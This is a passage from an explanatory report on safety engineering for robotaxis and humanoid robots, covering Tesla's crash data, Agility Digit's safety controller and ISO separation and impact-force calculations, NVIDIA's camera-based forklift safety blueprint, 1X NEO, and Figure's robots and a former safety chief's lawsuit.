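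Tesla has moved fastest. In *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, Bonk (2026) reported that the company started supervised taxi rides in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, and that its Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision by August 2026. The Cybercab now carries passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to introduce it in Miami on 10 December. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari uses a crowd-sourced tracker to put the whole fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles.

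This progress counts against one Mobileye prediction. In 2023 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua thought an end-to-end system might manage a few hours between failures, orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs, and they estimated that Tesla's latest demonstration had reached roughly one hour. Three years later Tesla runs an end-to-end system in cars that nobody on board can steer, though there is little data on whether it does so safely enough.

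Tesla's own figures are hard to interpret. In July it reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" covers every crash that matters, a clean record over that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate of one per 127,000 miles. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles. Tesla reached a million unsupervised miles by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and on 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari could not establish whether the 10 million includes supervised driving, or testing before paid rides began. A crash rate based on those miles could therefore mix cars that had a human guard with cars that did not.

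Cybercabs were involved in eight crashes in their first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). These reports are concerning but inconclusive, because the count includes any crashes that other drivers caused, and a crash rate cannot be calculated without the Cybercabs' mileage.

More data is available on Tesla's supervised cars. Motorhead counts 414 crashes off the highway in which airbags deployed between January and September 2026, up 186% on a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. The newsletter finds that crashes have grown faster than miles driven, and disputes Tesla's claim of nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. City driving rose from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's safety reports over the same year, which would explain some of the increase but seems too small to explain all of it.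 A driver was also responsible for watching the road, so the crash counts reflect the combined performance of the network and its human guard.

Philip Koopman, who has long studied autonomous vehicle safety, grants that people found Tesla's software much better after the switch to end-to-end learning, but in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* he calls the approach "seductive" and "dangerous for safety". Another researcher, Missy Cummings, warns in the same article that cars driven this way could fail when a scene doesn't match the patterns they have seen. Tesla could test that warning by publishing how its taxis perform in unusual scenes, how many miles they drove unsupervised, and a record of every time a remote operator stepped in.

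## Agility's Digit: a separate safety controller and a fenced work area

A stopped car stays where it is with its power off, but a two-legged robot must keep balancing to stay upright, so its guards can't simply switch it off. Agility Robotics, a company in Salem, Oregon, has worked on this problem over several generations of Digit, a humanoid robot that mostly moves plastic bins in warehouses and factories. Digit works at nine customer sites and has logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Agility still keeps all of these robots behind barriers.

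### From a stop button to an onboard safety controller

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes Digit's safety guards starting with the third generation, whose only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. Someone had to watch the robot, notice the danger and press the button in time.

Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, which created a new danger. If communication failed, Digit shut down and fell over, and the heavy robot could land on anyone next to it. Shutting down when a signal disappears is good design on most machines, because a broken cable may have cut off the signal.

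The next version of Digit had its safety controller on board. The controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a dedicated computer of the kind that runs factory machinery, and it can step in if Digit's main control system has a software bug or has "made a bad decision". Agility also gave customers' staff a pendant for intervening by hand and added a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot has come to a controlled halt.

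According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the PLC's safety functions meet performance level d, the second highest of five. A function at that level fails dangerously once every one million to ten million hours. The rating covers how reliably the PLC works when needed, not how often Digit's main system needs correcting.

Agility has not published what the PLC treats as a bad decision. A controller like this can easily compare a joint's speed with a limit or detect that the main computer has stopped responding, but it almost certainly can't detect that Digit is stacking bins in front of a fire exit.

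Agility concluded that these measures were "still not enough to guarantee the safety of people" near the robot. Each Digit therefore works inside a workcell, an area enclosed by physical barriers. Like the ban that keeps Waymo's cars off freeways, the barriers are crude, but they don't depend on detecting anyone or predicting what the machine will do.

The fencing also takes up a lot of room. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres. Because the barriers keep people away from Digit, its 65,000 hours provide little evidence about how it behaves around them.

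### Why cutting the power makes Digit fall

The simplest way to stop a machine is a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately. This usually works for an industrial arm bolted to the floor, because the arm coasts or brakes to a standstill and stays there.

Cutting power to stop a walking humanoid makes it fall, because its weight is always moving towards where its next foot will land and it can't take that step without power. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which supplies safety equipment to Agility, warns in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

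Four Siemens engineers call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026). They set out to find exactly where certification fails. They had a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, pick up and put down a one-inch cube in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of the area, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything passing through, covered the open side.

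When someone breaks a light beam, a safety PLC sends a stop command to the robot over a wireless link designed for safety signals. If the link fails, the robot is meant to stand still. Engineers can calculate the reliability of every part up to where the command leaves the PLC. In a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machinery, the detecting and deciding parts together fail dangerously about six times per billion hours.

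In that ordinary design, the last part is a pair of heavy-duty switches that cut the power, and their failure rate is known too. On the humanoid, the last part is the robot's own balancing policy, running beside an ordinary Linux program that receives the stop command. This last part has no certified failure rate, so Ding and colleagues make no safety claim for the whole chain, however good its first two parts are.

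This departs from the Simplex architecture, in which the fallback is a simple controller that engineers have verified. A balancing robot's fallback has to balance, which is one of the hardest things the robot does. If the balancing policy has failed, the robot may be unable to carry out a stop that the guard triggers.

Digit's category 1 stop reduces the danger but does not remove that dependence. The stop also ends with the power off, so Digit presumably has to lower itself into a posture it can hold without its motors. Agility has not published which program controls the robot during the stop, or how often the stop fails.

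### The distance a robot must keep

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2011 edition did not deal with robots that share space with people, so in 2016 a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, set limits for them. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the texts and finds that the 2025 edition incorporates much of that specification. The standard's part for robot manufacturers excludes mobile platforms, so it does not cover Digit. But the standard's limits are the obvious starting point for judging a humanoid near people.

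The first limit concerns distance. A robot must be far enough from a person to stop before the two meet, even if the person keeps walking towards it. The required separation is

*S* = *v*_h·(*T*_r + *T*_s) + *v*_r·*T*_r + *B* + *C* + *Z*

where *v*_h is the person's speed, *v*_r the robot's speed towards the person, *T*_r the time the robot takes to react and *T*_s the time it then takes to stop. *B* is the distance the robot travels while braking. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensors register it, and *Z* for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

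*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives figures for a small robot arm as a person reaches towards it at 0.8 metres per second. The table compares them with figures for a hypothetical humanoid that walks at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and needs 0.8 seconds to halt. The person approaching the humanoid walks at 1.6 metres per second, the speed engineers usually take from another standard, ISO 13855. Both braking distances assume steady deceleration.

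| Part of the formula | Small arm | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 0.8 × 0.23 = 0.18 m | 1.6 × 1.0 = 1.60 m |
| Robot's travel while it reacts | 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.02 m | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
| Robot's travel while it brakes | 0.02 m | 0.40 m |
| Reach and measurement margins | 0.12 m | 0.30 m |
| Required separation | about 0.35 m | 2.50 m |

Most of the 2.5 metres of space the humanoid needs is the distance a person walks in the second the robot takes to stop. The robot's slow stopping therefore adds more to that space than its walking speed does. It is also hard to give a biped a single stopping time, because the time depends on where the robot is in its stride when the stop command arrives.

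The same rule can also limit a robot's speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) rearranges the formula to give the highest speed at which a robot may approach a person at a given distance. The invented humanoid could walk at 1 metre per second when the person is 2.5 metres away, but only at 0.77 metres per second at 2 metres and 0.24 metres per second at 1 metre. It would have to be standing still by the time the person is about 0.6 metres away.

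*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) argues that checking only the current distance between robot and person is a mistake, because the gap may shrink a lot while the robot brakes. Its guard predicts the smallest gap over the whole stopping movement and limits the robot's acceleration accordingly. This is the same idea as the recovery region of the Simplex architecture, except that the obstacle is a walking person instead of a wall.

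Even a perfect separation rule ensures only that the robot will have stopped by the time a person reaches it. That is enough for an arm on a pedestal, but a humanoid is tall and must keep balancing after it stops, and a person might still walk into it.

The rule is also a poor fit for the work that humanoids do. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told Tech Briefs (2025) that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding all contact, whereas the whole value of a humanoid is that it can "go out and touch things". A humanoid's guard has to distinguish the bin the robot should grasp from the arm of a worker reaching for the same bin, which depends partly on identifying the objects.

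### How hard a robot may hit

The second limit is for robots that may touch people. It treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring. A spring of stiffness *k* can absorb an energy of *F*²/2*k* before the force on it exceeds *F*, the most that the specification permits for that part. The energy available in the collision is ½·*μ*·*v*², where *v* is the speed at which the two meet and *μ* is their reduced mass, found by multiplying the two masses and dividing by their sum. Setting the energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

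*v* = *F* / √(*k*·*μ*)

If a robot arm's moving parts weigh 20 kilograms, ISO/TS 15066 counts half of that, 10 kilograms, as the arm's effective mass in a collision. For a brief knock to the chest, reasonable values are a permitted force of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kilograms. The reduced mass of the arm and body is then 10 × 40 ÷ 50, or 8 kilograms, and the speed limit is 280 ÷ √(25,000 × 8), or 0.63 metres per second.

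A hand is about three times as stiff, but its mass is only around 0.6 kilograms, so the robot knocks it aside instead of pressing into it. At the same permitted force, the speed limit for the hand is about 1.4 metres per second. A guard that can't identify which part of the body is in the way has to use the lower speed.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) criticises the limit as "severely conservative". Counting half the robot's moving mass often overstates its effective mass at the point of contact, and the calculation assumes that the robot and the body part move together after the collision, without rebound.

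The formula can also be too lenient when used where it doesn't apply. A person standing against a wall can't move away from the blow, so the reduced mass no longer describes the collision. A paper named after the specification, *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), examines four interpretations of the specification's text for a body part trapped while the robot is still moving, and they lead to different risk assessments.

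*Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Digit 5, the generation Agility unveiled in September 2026, weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms). Halving that mass and applying the chest formula gives a speed limit of about 0.36 metres per second, less than a quarter of walking speed. This is only a rough indication, because the halving rule was meant for arms.

A fall would be far worse. If Digit 5's centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres, the fall would release about 1,000 joules, while the chest values above correspond to a collision limit of about 1.6 joules. Only part of the fall's energy would reach a person underneath, but even 1% would exceed that limit.

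This helps explain why Agility is aiming for separation. Wise defines cooperative safety as people and robots being able to share a space without touching the same things, and collaborative safety as both being able to handle the same object at once. In 2025 she said no humanoids were cooperatively safe. Makers of home robots can't expect people to keep their distance, so they rely much more on limiting the robot's force.

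### A standard for robots that balance

Neither limit covers what happens if the robot loses its balance, a gap that ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill. According to ISO, it will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need continuous control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home.

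ISO 25785-1 covers the robot itself. A second part will cover installing robots for a particular job. Much of the risk depends on the installation, since the same Digit may be harmless behind a conveyor and dangerous at the top of a staircase. A separate draft for ordinary industrial mobile robots excludes balancing machines, which ISO 25785-1 covers.

Agility proposed the standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, and one of its employees, Kevin Reese, is project leader in the American delegation's leadership group. The company is helping to write the rules for its own product. This is normal in standards work, where the manufacturers have most of the knowledge, and competitors such as Boston Dynamics are in the same group.

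Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). By mid-2026 the text had reached the committee-draft stage, when the responsible committee reviews it before a wider vote. If the timetable holds, ISO will publish the standard around mid-2028. Agility plans to start selling Digit 5 commercially in late 2027, so the first customers to take down their barriers may do so before the standard is published.

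Novanta, a components maker that takes part in the drafting, writes that the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This would allow a learned balancing policy, but manufacturers would have to produce evidence that the policy will still be working when the guard depends on it, a problem Ding and colleagues also ran into.

### A small network with the same kind of guard

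The policy Agility has described for keeping Digit upright is thousands of times smaller than the backbone of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics explains how to train a whole-body control foundation model* (2025) reports that the policy has fewer than a million parameters. It is an LSTM, an older type of network that retains information from recent steps.

Agility trains the network by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator. The network trains for decades of simulated time, which takes three or four days, and then runs on the real Digit without further training. It receives a reward for bringing the robot's hands close to target positions. Agility picks these targets at random from everywhere Digit can reach, because recordings of human movement contain few examples at the edges of that space.

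The network receives target positions and orientations for the arms and torso and computes how to reach them without falling. It contains no language model and has never been trained on web images or text. Other programs set the targets. In one demonstration, an object detector located groceries and Digit followed a hand-written sequence of steps for handling them. In another, Agility used a research version of Gemini to direct the robot.

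Digit's movements come from a network with no pretrained backbone, yet Agility guards the robot with a safety PLC, a controlled stop and a wall. These guards would make just as much sense if engineers had written the controller by hand. The current Digit weighs 73 kilograms and can lift another 16. However its software was made, it is dangerous when it malfunctions, and a factory's safety inspector will ask for a stop function.

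Agility describes the network as an "always on" safety layer because it keeps the robot upright whatever the programs above it request. If Gemini commanded an awkward reach, the network would make the robot step or shift its weight to avoid falling. The small network therefore limits the consequences of the large model's choices, and the PLC provides a further safeguard in case the small network fails. But the network protects only against falls, so it would also keep the robot steady while it carried out a harmful request.

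### Digit 5 and the detection of people

Digit 5 is designed to work without barriers. Koetsier describes three layers of protection: software that detects people and triggers a response, lights and sounds that warn them the robot is about to move, and an independent safety controller that backs up both. The controller can respond in stages as someone comes nearer, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026).

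When Digit detects a person, it may step out of the way, stop, or sit down. The response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected", according to Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Sitting makes sense for a machine whose worst failure is a fall, because a seated robot has less far to drop and probably needs less effort to stay balanced. This brings it closer to the kind of safe state that an industrial arm has.

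The detection software uses machine learning and will run on IGX Thor, an industrial computer from NVIDIA. IGX Thor is the basis of Halos for Robotics, the robot version of the safety package that NVIDIA sells for cars. The computer's chip contains a "safety island", a separate set of processors with its own power supply and clocks, so it can keep monitoring if the main processors fail. NVIDIA rates the island for higher integrity than the rest of the chip. A network that finds people in camera images needs far more computing power than such an island is built to supply, so Digit's detector will presumably run on the main processors while simpler programs supervise it.

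Even on reliable hardware, the detector could miss a worker crouching behind a pallet. Suppose people come close to a Digit ten times an hour, and Agility wants the detector to miss someone no more than once in a million hours, the weaker end of performance level d. The detector could then miss no more than one approach in ten million. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, Agility would need about 30 million approaches without a miss. At ten an hour, that would take three million hours, roughly 46 times as long as all Digits together have worked for customers.

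Simulated scenes and recorded video can supply many of those approaches if they resemble what the cameras will see in real warehouses. The target is also demanding, since most missed people would come to no harm. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI in safety functions, is still being prepared. Agility Robotics is contributing to it and says it wants to measure how often its models fail, find out why, and keep checking them in use in case conditions change.

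Agility has also joined NVIDIA's inspection laboratory, which will check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before an outside agency such as TÜV Rheinland decides on certification. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls this inspection independent. The accredited laboratory may well do careful work, but NVIDIA owns it and also sells the computer and the operating system, so the outside agency's decision will carry more weight.

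Ding and colleagues were more cautious about perception. Their robot also had a lidar that stopped it in front of obstacles, but they left it out of the safety argument because they had not established how reliable or independent it was. Agility intends to rely on its detector for part of its safety argument. In the workcell, a wall still separated the robot from anyone who went undetected. Without the wall, the detector and the responses it triggers have to provide that protection.

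Agility is adding some protection from outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that FORT Robotics will supply a pendant for stopping a Digit instantly and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. Early customers are due to receive Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well these protections work.

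### Muting a forklift's safety system

NVIDIA has published a more detailed design for guards that use outside sensors. Its Outside-In Safety Blueprint is open-source software that connects cameras on a warehouse's walls or ceiling to the machines on the floor. NVIDIA's example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers.

The forklift has its own safety system, which slows or stops it near obstacles. Inside a trailer there are walls and cargo on every side, and the system may take them for hazards, so the forklift crawls or stops altogether. Switching the system off would solve this but would leave nothing to protect a worker who walked in. The blueprint switches it off only while the cameras show that nobody is near:

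1. Cameras watch the loading area and the trailer's entrance. Neural networks find and track the people and vehicles in the images.
2. Software turns the tracks into simple events, such as "a person has entered the loading area" or "the forklift has crossed the line into the trailer".
3. Another program combines the events from different cameras. It discards those that arrive too late and forwards those that meet a high confidence threshold.
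4. A state machine, a small program that moves between a fixed set of conditions according to written rules, receives the events. It runs on the safety island, away from the neural networks.
5. If the forklift is inside the trailer and no worker is in the loading area, the state machine mutes the forklift's onboard safety system, and the forklift works at full speed.
6. When a worker enters the area, the state machine turns the onboard system back on.

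A separate monitor checks whether the cameras are still fit for the job. If a light goes out, steam covers a lens or a connection drops, the images may no longer resemble the networks' training images. The monitor then sends an alert, and the state machine restores the forklift's own safety system until conditions improve.

The state machine's written rules, like those in Waymo's validation layer, act on what neural networks detect. Most guards in earlier sections add protection, but here the learned component takes it away, so a worker it misses is in more danger than if the cameras had never been installed.

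This makes the confidence threshold important. Requiring high confidence before treating a loading area as empty is sensible, but even a doubtful sighting of a person should restore the onboard system immediately, and a filter that forwards only confident events could block that sighting. The state machine may also continue to treat the area as clear if the software discards a late message that a worker has entered. NVIDIA lets developers customise this logic, and they would have to make sure that missing or uncertain information never counts as an empty area.

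The loading area must also meet a minimum size, which the separation formula gives. Suppose the forklift drives at 2 metres per second, the cameras and software take half a second to restore its onboard safety system, and it then needs one second to stop. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time. The forklift travels 1 metre before the system is restored and another metre while braking. The boundary must therefore be at least 4.4 metres from the forklift's nearest position, not including any margin for error and assuming that the onboard system detects the worker at once.

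The monitor is well suited to problems that affect the whole image, such as darkness or a blocked lens. But if a worker is already in the area, kneeling behind a stack of boxes in good light, the image may look normal and the worker could be missed. Several cameras at different angles make such a miss less likely, though networks with the same training could all fail to recognise an unusual posture.

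NVIDIA writes that, with this design, safety and productivity "are no longer in tension". This holds only while the cameras detect everyone who comes near. TÜV Rheinland has assessed the design of the trailer-loading example as a safety concept. NVIDIA has not published how often the cameras miss a worker or how long the forklift's own system takes to come back on.

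## Figure and 1X: limiting force in robots meant for homes

A home robot can't work behind barriers like those around Digit, because it has to pass people in corridors and hand them things. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, has built its humanoid NEO so that a collision should do little damage, whatever command caused it. Figure, a Californian company, also wants to put humanoids in homes, but its robot is twice as heavy as NEO, and the company has published less about what limits the robot's force.

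### How NEO's body softens a blow

NEO is 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kilograms), less than a quarter of Digit 5's weight, according to 1X's product page, *NEO*. Motors move its joints by pulling on tendons. A soft polymer lattice surrounds the hardware, and joint covers keep fingers out.

NEO's low weight gives it a higher contact-speed limit than Digit 5, but one still well below its walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. The formula used for Digit 5 gives a rough limit of 0.54 metres per second for NEO hitting someone's chest, compared with 0.36 for Digit 5.

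Padding can make a bigger difference, because it spreads the collision over a longer time. If the covering were a fifth as stiff as a human chest, NEO's speed limit would rise to about 1.3 metres per second. But the covering would have to compress by 5.6 centimetres before the force reached the permitted maximum, so a thinner layer would flatten first. 1X does not give the lattice's thickness or stiffness.

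The tendon drive affects how heavy the arm feels to the person it hits. Many robot joints use a small, fast motor with a lot of gearing. Gearing of 100 to 1 multiplies the motor's inertia by 10,000, so even a light arm can hit like a heavy one. Gearing of 10 to 1 multiplies it by only 100 but requires a stronger motor. 1X told The Robot Report that its motors have the highest torque density in the world, which would allow it to use less gearing. 1X also gives NEO's "backdrivability", how easily an outside push moves a joint, as 95%, without explaining the measurement. heise's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use* describes an earlier version whose limbs gave way when they hit a person or an obstacle.

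None of this requires software to detect a mistake. Suppose NEO mistakes a child's arm under a blanket for a cushion and reaches down quickly to grab it. The movement could pass any software check that relied on the same identification. The padding and the light arm would still soften the blow, as they would if a human operator had made the mistake. They are also unlikely to fail at the same time as the policy, since the poor lighting that confuses a camera doesn't affect padding.

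### What a soft body cannot prevent

1X publishes one measure of injury, a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. Car-safety engineers calculate HIC by taking the average acceleration of a dummy's head in multiples of gravity, raising it to the power 2.5 and multiplying by the duration in seconds, using whichever part of the impact gives the highest result. A head accelerated at 57 times gravity for a hundredth of a second scores about 245. American crash-test rules allow 700 for an adult-sized dummy and 390 for one the size of a one-year-old, so a score below 250 would be reassuring.

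1X does not state which part of NEO hit the head, how fast it was moving, or whether the number comes from a physical test. HIC also does not measure cuts, eye injuries or crushed fingers.

1X lists a top speed of 8 metres per second for NEO's hands. At that speed, a collision with a hand and forearm of 1 kilogram effective mass would involve about 31 joules, about twenty times the chest limit. According to Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, NEO normally moves slowly. If software keeps it slow, part of NEO's protection depends on software.

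A light body also does little to limit a steady push. 1X says NEO can lift 154 pounds, which takes nearly 700 newtons, so it might be able to press someone against a wall with a similar force. Preventing that requires a cap on torque, and 1X does not publish one. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the hands 1X showed in July have touch sensors and force control. These should help NEO hold a glass without breaking it, but they work only if the software interprets the sensors correctly.

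Some household dangers have little to do with the robot's own force. NEO could pour boiling water over someone while using very little force. The simplest protection would be to forbid certain chores. 1X's specification for NEO limits the load on an arm to 18 pounds, but it does not exclude any chores, including carrying hot pans or using knives. The person or software controlling NEO therefore has to judge whether a chore is safe.

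### When a human operator takes over

A person often controls NEO, although 1X describes it as autonomous by default, using a vision-language model called Redwood AI. For a chore NEO hasn't learned, the owner can schedule an "Expert Mode" session, in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely, which helps it learn. Owners can also steer it with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

In practice, operators may do much of NEO's work. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that operators would control NEO at first, which raises privacy concerns because the work takes place inside the customer's home. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as a robot controlled by an operator wearing a headset. Both accounts are compatible with 1X's if NEO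 can do few chores on its own so far.

An operator guides NEO only when it lacks a skill, and only at times the owner has booked. The driver of a Mercedes-Benz CLA, by contrast, watches continuously and can correct a mistake. An operator guiding NEO will know not to mix bleach into a drink. But 1X does not describe anyone watching NEO when it works alone, or any signal that would call an operator if a familiar chore started to go wrong.

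### Figure's three networks

Figure introduced the first version of its policy, Helix, in February 2025. The company presented the main problem as how to extract the "common-sense knowledge" in vision-language models and turn it into robot control (Figure's *Helix*). That version controlled only the upper body. Its successor, Helix 02, controls the whole robot with three networks (Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*).

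| Network | Input | Output | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | The scene and spoken or written instructions | Goals, encoded as lists of numbers | Slow; Figure gives no figure |
| System 1 | System 2's goals, cameras in the head and palms, fingertip sensors, the state of the joints | A target for every joint | 200 times a second |
| System 0 | System 1's targets, the state of the joints, the motion of the body | Commands to the motors | 1,000 times a second |

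In Figure's main demonstration, the robot spent four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher, a sequence of 61 actions. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the dishes were plastic and that Figure did not report an error rate or the number of attempts.

System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. It has 10 million parameters and learned to balance by imitating more than 1,000 hours of human movement in simulation. This layer is now harder to verify, but the old code appears to have controlled balance and coordination rather than served as a guard, so replacing it may not have removed any protection.

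Figure writes that System 0 makes every movement smooth, safe and stable. Its listed inputs include no camera images or touch readings, so "safe" can mean little more than staying upright and moving in a controlled way, as with Digit's balancing network. System 0 can't detect a person in the robot's path before touching them, though it might then register the contact as resistance in the joints.

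A guard would have trouble checking the robot's goals, because System 2 passes them to System 1 as numbers that only a network can interpret. The guard would have to check the original instruction or detect danger from the robot's movements.

### The limits and certificates Figure has published

Figure's description of Helix 02 gives no maximum force, torque or speed, though such limits may exist, and it mentions no separate safety controller like Digit's. Motor electronics usually cap the current, and therefore the torque, but a cap chosen to protect a motor can be far too high to protect a person. The fingertip sensors can detect a force of three grams, but Figure presents them as a way to grip delicately, not as a trigger for stopping.

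Figure writes that Figure 03, its current robot, has foam at its pinch points, soft textiles over its hard parts and 9% less mass than Figure 02. Sacra's *Figure AI* puts its weight at 61 kilograms. A fall that lowered its centre of mass by 0.8 metres would release about 480 joules, compared with 235 for NEO, and either robot's fall could seriously injure a small child.

In January 2025 Figure announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety, led by Robert Gruendel, a former Amazon robotics safety engineer. Gruendel wrote that Figure had agreed a formal plan with an independent laboratory to certify the robot's battery, electrical system and "functional safety control system" (Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace*), so Figure was at least planning some kind of safety controller. heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of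 humanoid robots* reports that the centre was also to test whether the robots could recognise people and animals and move out of their way.

Of those three certificates, Figure has announced only the one for the battery, to UN38.3, which covers the safe transport of lithium batteries and has no bearing on how hard the robot can hit. In a job advertisement on ev.careers, Figure seeks someone to "define the right certification roadmap". The wording may be routine, but it suggests that certification of the whole robot is not close.

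### The former safety chief's lawsuit

Gruendel sued Figure on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported. He alleges that Figure fired him for warning that its robots were dangerous. A Figure spokesperson called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court" and said the company dismissed him for poor performance.

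The most serious technical allegation concerns impact tests on Figure 02 in July 2025. The complaint, described in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain. Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. These ratios depend on the thresholds he used, which part of the robot struck, and what it struck. They also describe the older robot, but a 9% reduction in mass would lower the peak force by less than 5% at the same speed, so any large improvement in Figure 03 would have to come from padding or speed limits.

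Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. An emergency stop, which he says Figure began to develop and then largely abandoned, would have done little to prevent that punch, because a hand moving at 5 metres per second covers half a metre in a tenth of a second, before anyone could press a button. The stop could have prevented a second punch, but weakening the first would have required a limit that was already active when the arm began to move.

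Gruendel's account of the safety plans covers most of his time at the company:

- In his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment.
- Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer approved a safety plan but disliked putting product requirements in writing.
- Figure showed investors a safety plan and then weakened it, which he warned could look fraudulent.
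- Someone removed a safety feature because of how it looked, without the approval of the safety staff.

Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, citing a "change in direction", according to the complaint as summarised in DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The dismissal came days after his most detailed written warnings, in which he also objected to an end to certification work. Under one of the California laws he relies on, a court presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut the presumption. The remedies he seeks include lost pay and punitive damages.

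No court had tried any of these claims by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). A verdict might not settle how dangerous the robot was, because the main whistleblower law protects an employee who reasonably believed he was reporting a violation. A jury could therefore find for Gruendel without deciding whether his force calculations were right. The test records would be more useful than a verdict for judging the robot, and they might become public during the case.

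### What has happened in homes

In Figure's largest published test in homes, in September 2026, robots running Helix 2.5 attempted chores in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where they had not trained. The chores included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The robots finished the whole task in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour did so in 9%. If the two versions had the same backbone, its inherited knowledge was not nearly enough to do these chores without the extra data.

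A success rate is a poor measure of safety. A robot can fail harmlessly by stopping halfway through folding a towel, and a trial may still count as a success if the robot knocks over a lamp before it finishes the bed. Also, 420 trials are too few to estimate the injury rate precisely. Even if nobody was hurt, the true rate could be as high as one injury in 140 trials.

Adcock said in November that he hoped, but did not promise, that a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months. He says Figure will sell to consumers only after it proves the robot is safe and reliable. He also says the company has well over a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. A log of every unintended contact there would be better evidence of safety than the home trials, but Gruendel alleges that in 2025 Figure had no system for recording near misses.

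NEO is further along commercially, at $20,000 or $499 a month, but 1X's product page does not report the number of hours worked in homes, injuries, or chores that an operator had to finish. Modern Robotics notes that nobody has independently tested Figure's home demonstrations. The impact figures come from 1X for NEO and from a dismissed employee for Figure 02, both of whom have a stake in the results. A crash-test laboratory could have each robot strike an instrumented dummy at its top speed and then fall on it, but no such results appear to be public for either robot.

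## Google DeepMind and research filters: safety trained in and safety added outside

Google DeepMind makes models for robots that other companies build, including Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2, so it can't soften a robot's body the way 1X did with NEO. It deliberately relies on what its models inherit from Gemini to avoid some kinds of harm, and leaves other kinds to conventional controls. University researchers have been testing a program that corrects a policy's movements when they would cause a collision, whatever the policy has learned about safety.

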